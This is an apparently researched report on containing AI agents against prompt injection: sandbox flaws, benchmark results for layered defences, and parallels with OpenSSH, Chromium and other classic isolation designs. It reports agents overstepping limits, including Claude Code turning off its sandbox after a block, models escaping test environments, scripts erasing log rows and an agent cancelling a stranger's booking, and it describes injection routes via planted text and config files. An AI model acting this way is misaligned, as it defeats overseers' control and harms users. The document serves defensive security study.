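Anthropic now treats each entry on the list as permission to use every function at that address, whereas it had previously thought of the list as a set of safe destinations. In this case, those functions included uploads to anyone's account. OpenAI warns of the same problem with Codex, since an attacker may have an account on an approved site. Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a proxy that accepts requests to its service only if they carry the token issued to that virtual machine. The proxy has to run inside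 the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers.

Anthropic says that only two of the six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine would still work if the agent gained full control of the system inside it. A proxy that runs inside the machine is presumably not one of the two.

The third problem was that effective isolation also blocked security monitoring. Many companies install software that watches each computer for suspicious activity, and their security teams had counted on it to cover every program. They found that it couldn't monitor Cowork, because the virtual machine that confined Claude also kept the security software out. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs of Cowork's activity, but acknowledges that reading logs afterwards isn't the same as live monitoring.

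Anthropic generally advises choosing widely used components over home-made ones. It reports that gVisor, the hypervisors and the kernel's filters all held, while the proxy it had written itself failed. This is plausible, because attackers have been testing the standard components for years, but the account reflects only the failures that Anthropic knew about in May.

### Files that other programs trust

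In July 2026 Cohen and colleagues at Pillar Security published seven flaws in four coding agents: Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In most cases the agent stayed within its sandbox. It wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on that file with the user's full access.

An agent that can write only inside the project folder can still affect the rest of the computer, contrary to what the designers had assumed. Editors, version control tools and language add-ons read settings from that folder, and some settings name a program to run. People used to write those files and colleagues used to review them, so toolmakers had little reason to treat them as unsafe.

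The other flaws had related causes. Some sandboxes blocked only a list of known dangers, and the list was incomplete. Three of the agents could reach a background service that had more privileges than they did and carried out their requests outside the sandbox.

According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Cursor and OpenAI patched their products, but Google did not patch the two Antigravity flaws. Google rated them as hard to exploit because the developer must first trust a project that contains planted instructions. Pillar replied that developers do this every day. Pillar sells software that monitors such hand-offs between programs, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Its researchers reproduced the flaws, but their summary doesn't report any real attacks that used them.

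Cohen and colleagues recommend that sandboxes deny everything by default, and that agents get explicit approval before they create or change anything that runs automatically. They also recommend that helper programs run under the same limits as the agent, and that computers record which files an agent wrote. The limits on helper programs would protect most reliably, because they don't depend on anyone recognising a dangerous file, but they would require changes to many tools that agent makers don't control.

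Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from changing particular files inside the project folder, such as its own settings, editor settings and scripts that Git runs automatically. Users can't exempt a single file from this rule. Some ordinary Git operations fail because they need to replace a protected file. Anthropic also offers the sandbox as a separate program. On Linux, that version lists the files to protect at launch, so it doesn't protect any that the agent creates later. Anthropic advises users to review the writable folders after an unattended run.

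A stronger boundary around the agent doesn't solve this, because the files cross it by design. Docker's sandboxes are small virtual machines, but a user can still connect one directly to a folder on the host, where the agent's edits immediately change the user's own files. Docker also offers a sandbox without this connection, in which the agent works on separate files and the user can review the changes before any program on the host reads them. However, reviewing a large set of changes is as tiring as reviewing a long series of permission requests.

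### Would a stronger sandbox be enough?

*When AI goes rogue* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) and *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) report that capable models escaped from test environments and ordinary virtual machines in 2026. This casts doubt on Anthropic's advice to rely on mature components, since a persistent model may find flaws that people have missed in years of attacks.

Schneier, a security expert, endorses a tester's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain an agent skilled at hacking. The tester argues that such a machine includes too much code that an agent can attack, and that even a harmless feature like a display adds more. The argument still supports using sandboxes, but ones with less code. A reader's comment on Schneier's post quotes the tester as saying that the same agent crashed a computer running Firecracker but didn't get out, though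 it might have with more time. The tester recommends adding least privilege, monitoring, a time limit and a fresh environment for each task.

The agent in that test was GPT 5.6-Cyber, which was tested because it is skilled at attacking software. An ordinary assistant misled by a planted email would probably escape much less often. But designers can't count on that for long, because general models keep getting better at attacking software too.

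James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali have proposed Guillotine, a new hypervisor designed specifically to hold powerful models (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). It would have no connection to outside networks, hardware would enforce its limits, and it would include fail-safes like those of a nuclear power plant. That isolation could suit a laboratory testing a dangerous model, but not an assistant that has to answer email.

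CoSAI accepts that any sandbox may have unknown flaws, so it puts as much weight on detecting escapes as on preventing them. It wants developers to test the limits before each run, for example by confirming that a forbidden connection fails. It also wants the sandbox to raise an alarm whenever it blocks something, because an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions may eventually find a way through. Recent incidents support this emphasis on detection. Anthropic discovered its own only when it reviewed 141,006 past test runs, and the organisations affected hadn't noticed anything. According to *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), an OpenAI team saw signs of unauthorised activity by agents in late May, but the company didn't act until early July.

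Even a perfect sandbox would not stop an agent from doing harm through a system it is allowed to use. CoSAI describes an Australian case in which an agent with access to a gym's booking system cancelled a stranger's reservation without being asked to. The agent stayed within its boundary, but the booking system did not check whose reservation it was cancelling. The system should have let customers cancel only their own reservations.

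CoSAI proposes attaching such conditions to the agent's authority, so that its credential specifies whose reservations it may change as well as which functions it may call. If the agent hands part of the job to another agent, the second should get no more authority than the first. A service that can't enforce the narrower limit should refuse the request. This approach requires every service the agent uses to cooperate, whereas a developer can install a stronger sandbox without anyone else's help.

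## How are layered defences tested, and how much does each layer add?

The email and calendar assistant could now have a model trained to resist planted instructions, a tool list for each request, a rule about whom it may write to, and a sandbox for its code. A company that uses all four layers needs to know how often an attack gets past all of them, and whether each layer prevents enough harm to justify the tasks it breaks.

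### Setting up the test

The tester first has to state what the attacker knows and can change. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who may know the model, the defence and sometimes the user's task, but who can write only in places an outsider controls and can't step in once the agent has started. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes a weaker attacker, who doesn't know which defence the agent uses and learns only how many attempts succeeded, for example by counting the payments that arrive. A low success rate is more reassuring against the attacker in *MetaPI*.

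The tester also has to decide what counts as an attack. Wang and colleagues ask who owns the text and what that person has the right to decide. Job applicants may describe their own skills in a résumé, but they can't decide to hire themselves, so a résumé that tells the recruiter's agent to do so is an attack. An unrelated email that changes the amount on a supplier's invoice is also an attack, but a supplier raising the amount on its own invoice is not. The rule excludes ordinary dishonesty from the score, so a low score is no evidence that an agent handles false invoices well.

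The tester also needs to measure utility both with and without an attack, because the two figures can differ a lot. PromptGuard2 is a filter that discards a tool's whole result when it detects an injection. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested it with GPT-4o, and the agent completed 60.0% of its tasks without an attack and 20.8% under attack. The discarded results often contained information the agent needed.

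To find out what each layer adds, testers have to run the system with and without it. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) did this on AgentDojo with two layers, both language models. The sanitiser rewrites each tool result to remove suspicious instructions. The minimiser removes unneeded private data from each tool call before the call runs.

| Layers in use | Attack success | Utility without attack | Utility under attack |
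|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| Minimiser | 18.2% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| Sanitiser | 0% | 74.1% | 69.2% |
| Both | 0% | 58.4% | 58.6% |

The sanitiser stopped every attack in the test, so adding the minimiser could not prevent any more. It did lower utility by about 16 points. On its own, the minimiser stopped about two-thirds of the attacks.

A layer's contribution doesn't always depend much on the other layers. In Shavit's audit of tool calls, requiring a fixed order of steps cut attack success by 2.1 points when added to a tool list alone, and by 2.2 points when argument limits were also in place.

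A tester can judge an outer layer fairly only by assuming that the inner one has failed. For the minimiser, that would mean turning the sanitiser off or using an attack that gets past it. Alhindi tested the tool limits on seL4 this way, using a script in place of the model.

### Multiplying the layers

Alhindi's experiment gives enough numbers to check how two layers combine. When the agent could call every function, attacks succeeded in 48% of runs. When the script attacked an agent with only the functions its task needed, 27% of the attacks got through. If the model and the tool limits failed independently, the combined rate would be

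0.48 × 0.27 ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. The measured rate was 7%.

The correct formula is

P(attack succeeds) = P(model is fooled) × P(limits fail, given that the model is fooled)

The 27% is the limits' failure rate across all attacks, but the formula uses the rate among attacks that fool the model. Alhindi followed up the 358 runs in which an attack had succeeded without limits. With limits on, the kernel stopped 233 of them by refusing a call the attack needed. Another 90 failed for other reasons, such as the model ignoring the planted text the second time. The remaining 35, about 10%, succeeded again. A further 17 attacks succeeded with limits on after failing without them, because the model's answers vary from run to run. In total, 52 of 747 runs with limits on succeeded, or 7%.

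The layers aren't independent, because the attacker's goal affects both. The limits can't stop an attack that uses only the functions the user's task needs, and 67 of the 249 cases were of this kind. Each was run three times, and attacks succeeded in 52 of the 201 runs, or about 26%. The model therefore seems to have been harder to fool in the cases where the limits gave no protection.

Another agent could show the opposite pattern. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, attacks that redirected an action the user had requested succeeded more often than attacks that added a new action. A tool list mainly stops added actions, so multiplying the two rates for such an agent could make the combination look safer than it is.

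A stronger attacker could push the 7% towards 27%, which is the rate if the planted text fooled the model every time and only the limits remained as protection. Real attacks could succeed more often than that, because the 27% depends on the goals that AgentDojo's designers chose. The limits let through 32% of the scripted attacks on the banking agent and 20% of those on the Slack agent. An attacker who knew the limits would choose a goal that the permitted tools can achieve, such as making a payment while the user is paying a bill.

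Layers that rely on the same kind of judgement are likely to fail together. Ma and colleagues tested three filters that look for text resembling an instruction. Some user requests, such as "do everything on my to-do list", leave the choice of action to outside text, so an attacker can write the harmful step as an ordinary list item. On such requests, adaptive attacks succeeded 46% to 54% of the time against each filter, so running two of them together would probably help little. Progent and two other defences that restrict actions kept the attack success rate at or below 11% on every type of request.

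### What no successes in 100 trials means

Suppose a tester tries 100 attacks and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero, since an attack that works 1% of the time will fail 100 times in a row more than a third of the time. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, set the chance of seeing no successes to 5%:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 3% as the upper limit at 95% confidence. The limit is roughly 3/n for n trials without a success, so 20 trials can't rule out a success rate of about 14%, and 1,000 can't rule out 0.3%.

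Shavit reports that in one version of the audit, the model that reviews flagged tool calls cleared none of 242 harmful calls. The quick rule gives an upper limit of 1.2% on the share of harmful calls it would clear, and Shavit's more cautious method gives 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the attacks the system will face. Running one planted sentence against 500 requests mostly tests the defence against that sentence, and a real attacker can write a different one. Shavit partly allows for repetition by calculating the margins of error from whole tasks rather than individual runs, since all the runs of a task share one plan.

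A zero attack success rate may also be due to the model rather than the defence. In Ma and colleagues' tests, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time without any defence, so any defence added to that model would have looked nearly perfect.

Testing can show that attacks rarely succeed, but no number of trials can guarantee that they never will. That guarantee has to come from the design and its assumptions. For example, the safety of the shopping agent depends on receiving only review scores from its quarantined reader. It also depends on most reviews of a product being honest, as Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) assume in *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*. A shop can check whether that assumption holds for its own reviews.

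### How a benchmark can flatter a defence

The best-known problem with tests of defences is that they use fixed attacks. Ma and colleagues had a language model revise each attack over six rounds, using only the number of successes as feedback. Against agents running on GPT-4o-mini, the attacks' success rate rose from 0% to 28.0% with the filter PIGuard in place, and from 12.6% to 33.4% with another filter, DataFilter. They automated the process because people often helped write the attacks in the earlier study that broke 12 published defences, which makes its tests hard to repeat.

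The results of an automated test depend on which model writes the attacks. When Wang and colleagues used a GPT model as the attacker, only 29% of the attacks succeeded, compared with at least 50% for three other models. The GPT model often refused to write the attacks, so a company that tested its agent with that attacker alone would have overestimated the agent's security.

Scoring can also be faulty. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the ASB benchmark counts any use of an attacker's tool as a successful attack, even when the tool does something harmless. They also take their sanitiser's perfect scores as evidence that the benchmarks are too easy, since such a simple defence shouldn't solve the problem.

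A defence can also gain an unfair advantage by using information from the test. Shavit's audit, published in November 2026, avoids three such leaks:

- The model that writes the plan of permitted calls never sees which tools the agent went on to use.
- Nobody adjusts the rules using the labels that mark which calls were attacks.
- The tasks used for design decisions are separate from those used for the main results. Every fifth task went into a development set of 21, which left 76 for the final test.

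The audit let 3.3% of attacks through on the final tasks and 10.2% on the development tasks. Developers usually expect a defence to do better on the development tasks, but these were also easier to attack without any defence. With so few tasks, the choice of tasks can change the result a good deal. Shavit also discloses that one measure, which covers only the harmful step of an attack, was added after the first results, and reports the figures both ways.

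In the seL4 experiment, by contrast, the permissions came from the answer key. Shavit's figures suggest how much this helps. Plans written from the request alone covered every call the agent made in only 85% of the ordinary runs. For the other 15%, someone has to either grant more access in advance, which would let more attacks through, or accept that some tasks will fail.

### Harder tasks

Simple tasks make defences that fix their permissions early look better than they are. According to Li and colleagues, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. Its tasks take about 3.5 steps on average and rarely involve more than one or two applications. The text the agent reads also contains few helpful instructions, such as a shop's message to log in before paying, so a defence can ignore every instruction in that text and still score well.

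AgentDyn's 60 tasks take about seven steps each across three applications, and every task requires new planning and contains at least one helpful instruction. Wang and colleagues instead converted existing tests of usefulness, such as AppWorld (a simulated set of everyday apps), into security tests. The table compares some of the results. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. DRIFT plans the permitted calls in advance and has a model judge any departures from that plan.

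| Defence | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: utility | AppWorld: attack success | AppWorld: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 82.5% |
| Spotlighting | 27.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% | 80.4% |
| PIGuard | 1.7% | 10.0% | – | – |
| Progent | 1.7% | 6.7% | – | – |
| DRIFT | 0.8% | 30.0% | 22.9% | 70.5% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.7% |

No defence did well on both measures in either test. Progent had barely reduced utility on AgentDojo, but with more tools and longer tasks, its rules gradually blocked almost everything the agent needed. AgentDojo's tool filter, which also did well there, completed only 8.3% of AgentDyn's tasks with GPT-4o. CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks because it can't revise its plan.

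DRIFT looks much safer on AgentDyn than on AppWorld. The two tests used different models and tasks, and AgentDyn used a fixed attack while AppWorld's attacks adapted to the defence. Li and colleagues say AgentDyn's attacks are weak against recent models and that they mainly wanted to measure usefulness.

These utility figures are probably too pessimistic for many real assistants. Every AgentDyn task requires replanning, whereas a company's workload will include plenty of simple requests. The agents were also told not to ask the user for confirmation, which rules out a common way of recovering from a blocked step. CaMeL's attack success rate of zero on AppWorld comes from only about 50 attacks, so on its own it is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. Wang and colleagues add that their method had trouble delivering attacks to CaMeL at all.

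In the AppWorld tests with no defence, attacks succeeded more than 20% of the time even against GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, two newer models that were among the most resistant.

### Testing a gate for commands

Coding agents need a different kind of test because the layer being tested has to interpret commands. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) studied a gate that receives a structured description of each command, including the files it would affect and where they are. The gate then allows the command, denies it or asks a person.

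The gate decided all 61 cases in a fixed set correctly. A perfect score might only mean that the cases were easy, so Jing planted 50 defects in the gate, one at a time, to see whether the cases would expose them. They exposed 46. One of the four missed defects stopped the gate from following links between files, and no test case had used such a link. The count also depended on the state of the machine, since deleting a single decoy file raised it to 47.

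In the next experiment, commands actually ran on a Linux machine. Of 65 test scripts, 57 should have been denied and 8 were harmless. Without the gate, 25 of the 57 had a forbidden effect. With the gate, none did, and all 8 harmless scripts ran. AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts programs, let 8 of the 25 through when given the same policy. One reason is that a program allowed to write in a folder can also destroy its contents.

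In these results, the system blocked only the commands that the gate denied. When it also blocked commands that the gate flagged for confirmation, it stopped all 8 harmless scripts. Comments and other surrounding text in the scripts had triggered the flags, and removing that text before the check solved the problem.

The gate did worse on 216 commands adapted from an earlier Windows study. It allowed 30 that should have been blocked according to the original study, though Jing had predicted it would allow none. Nine of these came from errors in adapting the commands, and in 11 the harmful part was in a document or script that the test had left out. The other 10 may be real gaps, because the Windows rules protected certain files by name and the Linux gate protects them by location.

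The study also found a flaw that the gate's perfect score had hidden. When the software couldn't parse a command, it passed the gate an empty description, which contained nothing to deny, so the gate allowed the command. The designers had assumed that a parsing failure would stop the process. The repaired version refuses any command it can't parse.

The gate is designed to evaluate each command separately, so it can't detect when one command has changed what the next one does. It analyses effects on files but can't predict the effects of a network request. A sandbox with egress control would cover network requests, which is a good reason to combine it with the gate. Jing wrote the rules, the test cases and the planted defects, so the same problems may be missing from all three.

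### Scores, red teams, proofs and incidents

Benchmarks are the best way to compare two versions of a system, because anyone can rerun the same tasks, but they cover only the attacks their designers thought of. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions. Yet in one of those papers, researchers planted false entries in agents' memories with a 98.2% success rate. A filter that checks only current web pages would miss an entry planted in an earlier session. Chu classified the papers without a second reviewer. The survey also left out most company reports, so private tests of this kind may exist.

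Expert red teams, people hired or invited to attack a system, can find weaknesses that a benchmark misses. In the study of 12 defences, human participants did better than the automated search. But a red team's results depend on who takes part and how long they have, so a later team may do better or worse for reasons unrelated to the system. This makes red teams a poor way to measure whether a new layer has helped.

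A formal proof covers every possible input, including attacks nobody has invented. The proofs for seL4 establish that a program can read and change only what its capabilities allow. According to Alhindi, the proofs assume that the hardware works and that the system starts correctly, and they don't cover information leaked through the timing of operations. They also can't establish that the capabilities granted were the right ones.

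In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment through a flaw in its only way out, a proxy for downloading software packages. The designers had relied on the proxy to restrict access to the outside, so it needed testing against hostile code as much as the sandbox did.

Records rarely include the number of failed attacks, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. They also omit anything nobody noticed, and an agent may be able to alter them. In Jing's experiment without the gate, the scripts could write to the test's own log, and one erased 47 rows while another added a false row. Jing now saves a copy of the log before each run and restores it afterwards, but advises that only a log the agent can't reach is properly protected.

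## How does this compare with sandboxing in other software?

Ordinary programs also have to handle data from strangers. A login server answers anyone who connects to it, and a web browser runs code from the sites its user visits. Engineers have long limited what such programs can do if an attacker takes them over, and many designs for agents borrow from that work.

### Splitting a login server in two

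OpenSSH is a program for logging in to a computer over a network. On the server, it needs superuser access (complete control of the machine) for tasks such as checking passwords. It also has to handle data from people whose identity it hasn't yet verified. In older versions, the same process did both jobs, so one programming error could give an attacker superuser access.

Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the work between two processes. A child process with no privileges and no access to files handles the network traffic, and a privileged process called the monitor does the few jobs that need superuser access. The developers wrote a short list of requests the child may send, which changes as the login proceeds. The child can have the monitor check a password or sign a message, but it can't read the password database or get the signing key. If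 the child sends a request that isn't allowed at the current stage, the monitor shuts down.

About a third of the code, including outside libraries, still ran with privileges. The split limited the damage from all five security flaws that the paper discusses, including some discovered after the researchers built it. It required changes to about 2% of the existing code and some 3,000 new lines. A typical login took 0.777 seconds with the split and 0.775 without it. According to OpenSSH, the split is now mandatory.

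The quarantined and privileged models follow the same design, with the controller passing limited messages between them. A proxy that adds an access token to an agent's request keeps the token hidden from the agent, just as the monitor signs a message without revealing the key.

### A separate process for each site

Early browsers ran everything in one process, so an attacker who took over the browser could steal files or install malware. Barth, Jackson and Reis described a different design for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. The rendering engine, which turns a page's code into what the user sees, runs in a sandbox, while a separate, privileged browser process interacts with the operating system.

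Chromium's *Sandbox* tells developers to assume that sandboxed code is malicious. When a page process needs something it can't open itself, the browser process checks the request against rules that Chromium's developers write. Nobody can change those rules for a page process once it has started.

Chromium also puts different sites in different processes where it can. According to Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers*, a page process should be unable to read another site's cookies or passwords, turn on the microphone without consent, or fake the address in the address bar, even if an attacker fully controls that process. The browser process relies on its own record of which site a page came from, not on what the page process reports. Android phones lack the resources to isolate every site, so only some sites get their own process.

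Google is extending this isolation to the agent in Chrome, which may interact only with sites relevant to its task. According to Google Cloud, a separate model also reviews a description of each proposed action and can veto it. That model doesn't receive the web pages, so text planted in them can't reach it directly, but its decision is still a judgement and may be wrong.

### Chromium's Rule of 2

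Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells developers that a piece of code should combine no more than two of these properties:

- It handles untrustworthy input.
- Its programming language is unsafe.
- It runs with high privilege.

In an unsafe language, such as C++, a programming mistake can corrupt memory and let an attacker run code. Under Chromium's Rule of 2, code should not combine an unsafe language with both untrustworthy input and high privilege. In *Chromium Docs*, Willison (2025) dates the rule to 2019 and notes that it resembles his lethal trifecta.

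A developer whose code has all three properties can rewrite it in a safe language, move it into a sandbox or accept only input whose source the software can verify cryptographically. The developer can also convert the input into a simpler format. For example, a sandboxed process can turn a complicated image file into a plain grid of pixels, so that the privileged process reads only the grid. Typed answers from a quarantined model work similarly. Chromium warns that a value in a safe format, such as a file path that leads out of its intended folder, can still be harmful.

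Meta says that Chromium's rule inspired its own Rule of Two for agents, but the two differ in what a developer can remove. Chromium's developers replaced a C++ parser with one written in Rust, a safe language, and users lost nothing. No equivalent replacement exists for a language model. Meta's rule in effect assumes that the unsafe component will remain, and divides privilege into access to private data and the power to act. To satisfy the rule, a designer usually has to give up something the user wants.

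Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* likewise requires developers to assume that an attacker who can control any of a model's input controls all of its output. The guidelines also forbid using a model to clean untrusted data, so they would rule out relying even on the sanitiser that stopped every attack in one AgentDojo experiment.

### Opening files and messages from strangers

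Word and Excel open files from the internet in Protected View, which Microsoft's *What is Protected View?* describes as a read-only mode with most editing functions turned off. Microsoft decides which files are treated as risky by default, but this can be changed in the settings. Users can still read the document, and can enable editing if they decide the file is safe, according to Microsoft's *Protected View*.

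Protected View in Microsoft Office resembles an agent that asks for approval before acting, and it has the same weakness, because one careless click removes the protection. But Protected View lets a person read a file at reduced risk before doing anything else with it, whereas reading the file is what exposes an agent to prompt injection.

An iPhone has to process an incoming iMessage before it can show a notification, so a malicious message can do harm before the user opens it. Attackers have exploited flaws in the code that does this. Apple now runs much of this processing in BlastDoor, a tightly restricted sandbox that passes the results to the rest of the system in a structured form. Apple sets the sandbox's rules, and the user has no decision to make.

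Apple's Lockdown Mode is for the few people who may be targets of sophisticated spyware. The user turns it on, and Apple decides what it restricts. The restrictions cover most types of message attachment, link previews and some web features, though the user can exempt trusted websites. Apple removes these features mainly because complex code is likely to contain flaws. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode mainly removes ways data could leave, because OpenAI can't remove the weakness in the model.

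### A process that can do almost nothing

Linux has an even stricter option called seccomp. Once a program turns on its strict mode, the kernel allows it only to read and write files that are already open, return from an interruption and exit. If the program attempts any other system call, the kernel kills it. The rules are part of the kernel, and the program can't turn the mode off.

A quarantined model is similar to a program in strict mode, but such a program is useful mainly for calculations whose results other software can check or handle safely. A model's summary may mislead its reader, and no simple program can check whether the summary is true.

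On Android, each app gets its own area for files, which other apps can't normally read. Most phone apps need more access than this, so Android defines permissions for things such as the user's location, and the app's developer chooses from them. The user can refuse the sensitive ones, and the operating system enforces the result. An agent's tool list works much like these permissions, except that a new request to the agent may need a new list.

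### Keeping data from running as instructions

A computer's memory holds both instructions and data. In a buffer overflow, a program receives more data than it has set aside room for, and the excess overwrites nearby memory. Attackers used to make the processor run some of that data as instructions. Operating systems now use a processor feature to make each region of memory either writable or executable, but not both. An attacker may still get data into memory, but the processor won't run it.

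This rule didn't end attacks on memory. Christodorescu and colleagues note that attackers can reuse instructions already in the program, much as an attacker can misuse an agent's permitted tools. Some software also needs an exception because it creates new instructions as it runs. On Windows, for example, Chromium applies a similar rule to page processes only if they don't compile JavaScript while running.

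Databases separate instructions from data in another way. In a parameterised query, the programmer writes the command with a placeholder for the value:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?`

The database interprets this command without the customer's name, which it receives separately and uses only for the comparison. If a visitor types a command instead of a name, the database searches for a customer whose name is that text and finds none.

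David C explains why a model has no equivalent of either protection. In a database, carrying out instructions and storing data are different operations, whereas a model only predicts the next token. Suppose a recruiter's software prompts a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The model predicts its answer from text that contains both instructions. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to ignore instructions in it, but these methods try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the model's design lacks.

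Such methods make the separation a matter of probability. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to memory protection that works only some of the time.

They argue that even perfect separation would not solve the whole problem, because data must influence what a model does if the model is to act on it. For example, a model has to follow the instructions for a tool in order to use it, and those instructions may come from a third party. A misleading example in them can lead the model to fill in the wrong values.

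The closest equivalent to a parameterised query is therefore outside the model. An opaque variable works like the question mark in the database command, because the privileged model chooses the operation without receiving the value. This stops working when the operation depends on the value.

### Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles

Least privilege is one of eight principles in the 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, who offered them as warnings, not absolute rules. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become standard practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had not.

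The principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a program has no access unless a rule grants it, applies well to agents. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that people notice a mistake in a list of permissions because it usually blocks something legitimate, but may miss a mistake in a list of prohibitions because it lets something through. Several agent failures were of the second kind, including those of the sandboxes that blocked only known dangers and the command gate that allowed anything it couldn't parse. But an agent may respond to a mistaken refusal by finding another way to finish the task, and then the user never learns that the rule was wrong.

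Complete mediation means checking every access, including during start-up and recovery. Anthropic broke this rule when Claude Code processed a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Checking each tool call is straightforward because the surrounding software has to carry it out. But complete mediation also requires a reliable way to identify the source of every request. In Alhindi's system, the seL4 kernel labels each call with a number that the agent can't change. The bank tool can use this number to identify which agent made the call, but not whose words led the agent to make it.

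Separation of privilege requires two parties to carry out a sensitive action. In Alhindi's payment team, one agent must approve a payment and another must make it. This helps if an attacker takes over only one agent's program, but it helps less against a planted email, because the email's text could reach both agents through the shared ledger, and both ran on the same model. The second check should be one that the text can't influence. NCC Group suggests a confirmation button that works independently of the agent, though the user still has to think before pressing it.

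The remaining four principles apply to agents unevenly:

- **Economy of mechanism.** Protection should be simple enough for people to inspect line by line. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, but nobody can inspect a model this way, which is a reason to keep models out of the part that enforces the rules.
- **Open design.** Protection should not depend on the attacker's ignorance. A tool list still blocks the tools it leaves out after an attacker has read it, whereas many filters fail once an attacker adapts to them.
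- **Least common mechanism.** Users and programs should share as little as possible, because anything shared can carry information between them. This applies directly to the payment team's ledger and to an assistant's long-term memory.
- **Psychological acceptability.** Protection should match the way users think about their goals. A user thinks about answering an email, but the application may ask for approval of a shell command.

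Saltzer and Schroeder added two ideas from physical security that they considered less suited to computers. One is to compare the effort an attack takes with the attacker's resources. They could count the 26⁴ = 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, but no such count exists for the texts that might mislead a model. The other is to rely on a record that reveals a break-in afterwards, but after a successful prompt injection the record may contain only an authorised call.

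### How agents differ

OpenSSH's developers could list every request the child process needs to make because logging in follows a fixed procedure. Chromium's developers can write a page's rules in advance because all pages need much the same things. The permissions an agent needs, however, depend on what the user has just asked for in ordinary language. The user may leave out a detail needed to write the rules, such as the payee of a bill.

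An attacker also often needs only the permissions the agent already has. In Provos and colleagues' design, someone who exploits a flaw after logging in gets only the access that this user already has, and the researchers rightly count the flaw as contained. The email assistant also runs with its user's access, but in that case the access is what the attacker wants. Every attack that got past Alhindi's kernel used only functions that the user's task needed. The payment team's approval agent could likewise approve a false invoice without exceeding its permissions.

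Another difference is that an agent may look for gaps in its sandbox even when nobody has attacked it. Chromium's developers rely on harmless code not trying to open resources it isn't allowed to access, so the sandbox hardly slows ordinary pages and a refusal is a useful warning sign. A harmless agent may still try to open them while looking for a way to finish its task. When Claude Code was blocked from running a program, it found another way to run it, and when the sandbox stopped that attempt, it turned the sandbox off. For agents, refusals are therefore a weaker sign of an attack, and small gaps are more dangerous.

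Finally, users want agents to have access to valuable data. A browser can keep web pages away from the user's files because few pages need them, but an email assistant has to read email to be useful. Browsers also stop one site from reading another's data, whereas a browser agent's job may be to copy an address from one site to another.

### Are these familiar failures with familiar remedies?

NCC Group thinks that established design principles would remove the risk of most serious attacks. It compares a model's ability to follow instructions with a browser's ability to run JavaScript. Neither is a flaw in itself, but both become dangerous when a stranger's instructions run in someone else's session. Engineers have decades of experience preventing that on the web.

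Some of the remedies are ordinary software security measures. The application should attach the user's own session token to each function the model calls, so that the usual permission checks apply. It should also fill in sensitive values itself, such as the ID of the account to change. A developer who instead writes a new check for every function may forget one, and that function will then work for anyone.

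Many agent failures support this view. The gym's booking system let an agent cancel a stranger's reservation because it lacked a basic ownership check. Cowork leaked files because its proxy checked the destination but not whose account would receive them. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a flaw in Amp, a coding agent that could edit the file listing the commands it was allowed to run without approval. They recommend preventing the agent from changing that file, which is standard advice for any security setting. In their written accounts, six of the 11 attacks they studied violated least privilege.

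Other failures have no such simple remedy. An agent that deletes the wrong job or acts on a false bug report is using access it was meant to have. A designer can restrict the agent further, but this can make it much less useful. OpenSSH's users lost a few thousandths of a second at login, whereas CaMeL roughly halved the share of tasks an agent completed in one test. When an application can't separate its instructions from its data, NCC Group recommends human approval, which proved a weak safeguard in Anthropic's experiment.

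NCC Group's argument is therefore weaker when an attacker can misuse access that the task itself requires.

Developers may also be slow to apply a remedy they already know. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, and David C writes that attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Better defaults made the flaw rare only after a decade of breaches. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most applications without designing for prompt injection.

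The table pairs each precedent with its closest counterpart.

| Precedent | Counterpart in language-model applications | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH's privilege separation | Quarantined and privileged models | The attacker wants the user's own access, which the agent needs |
| Browser page processes | Limiting an agent to relevant sites | The task may involve moving data between sites |
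| Chromium's Rule of 2 | Meta's Rule of Two | No safe version of the model exists |
| Protected View | Asking before each action | Prompt injection begins with reading |
| BlastDoor | A quarantined model with typed answers | Software may act on a false answer |
| Apple's Lockdown Mode | ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode | Planted text still reaches the model |
| Strict seccomp | A model with no tools | Its words can still mislead |
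| Mobile app permissions | A tool list for each task | The right list changes with each request |
| Non-executable memory | Marking text in the prompt as data | The model may follow it anyway |
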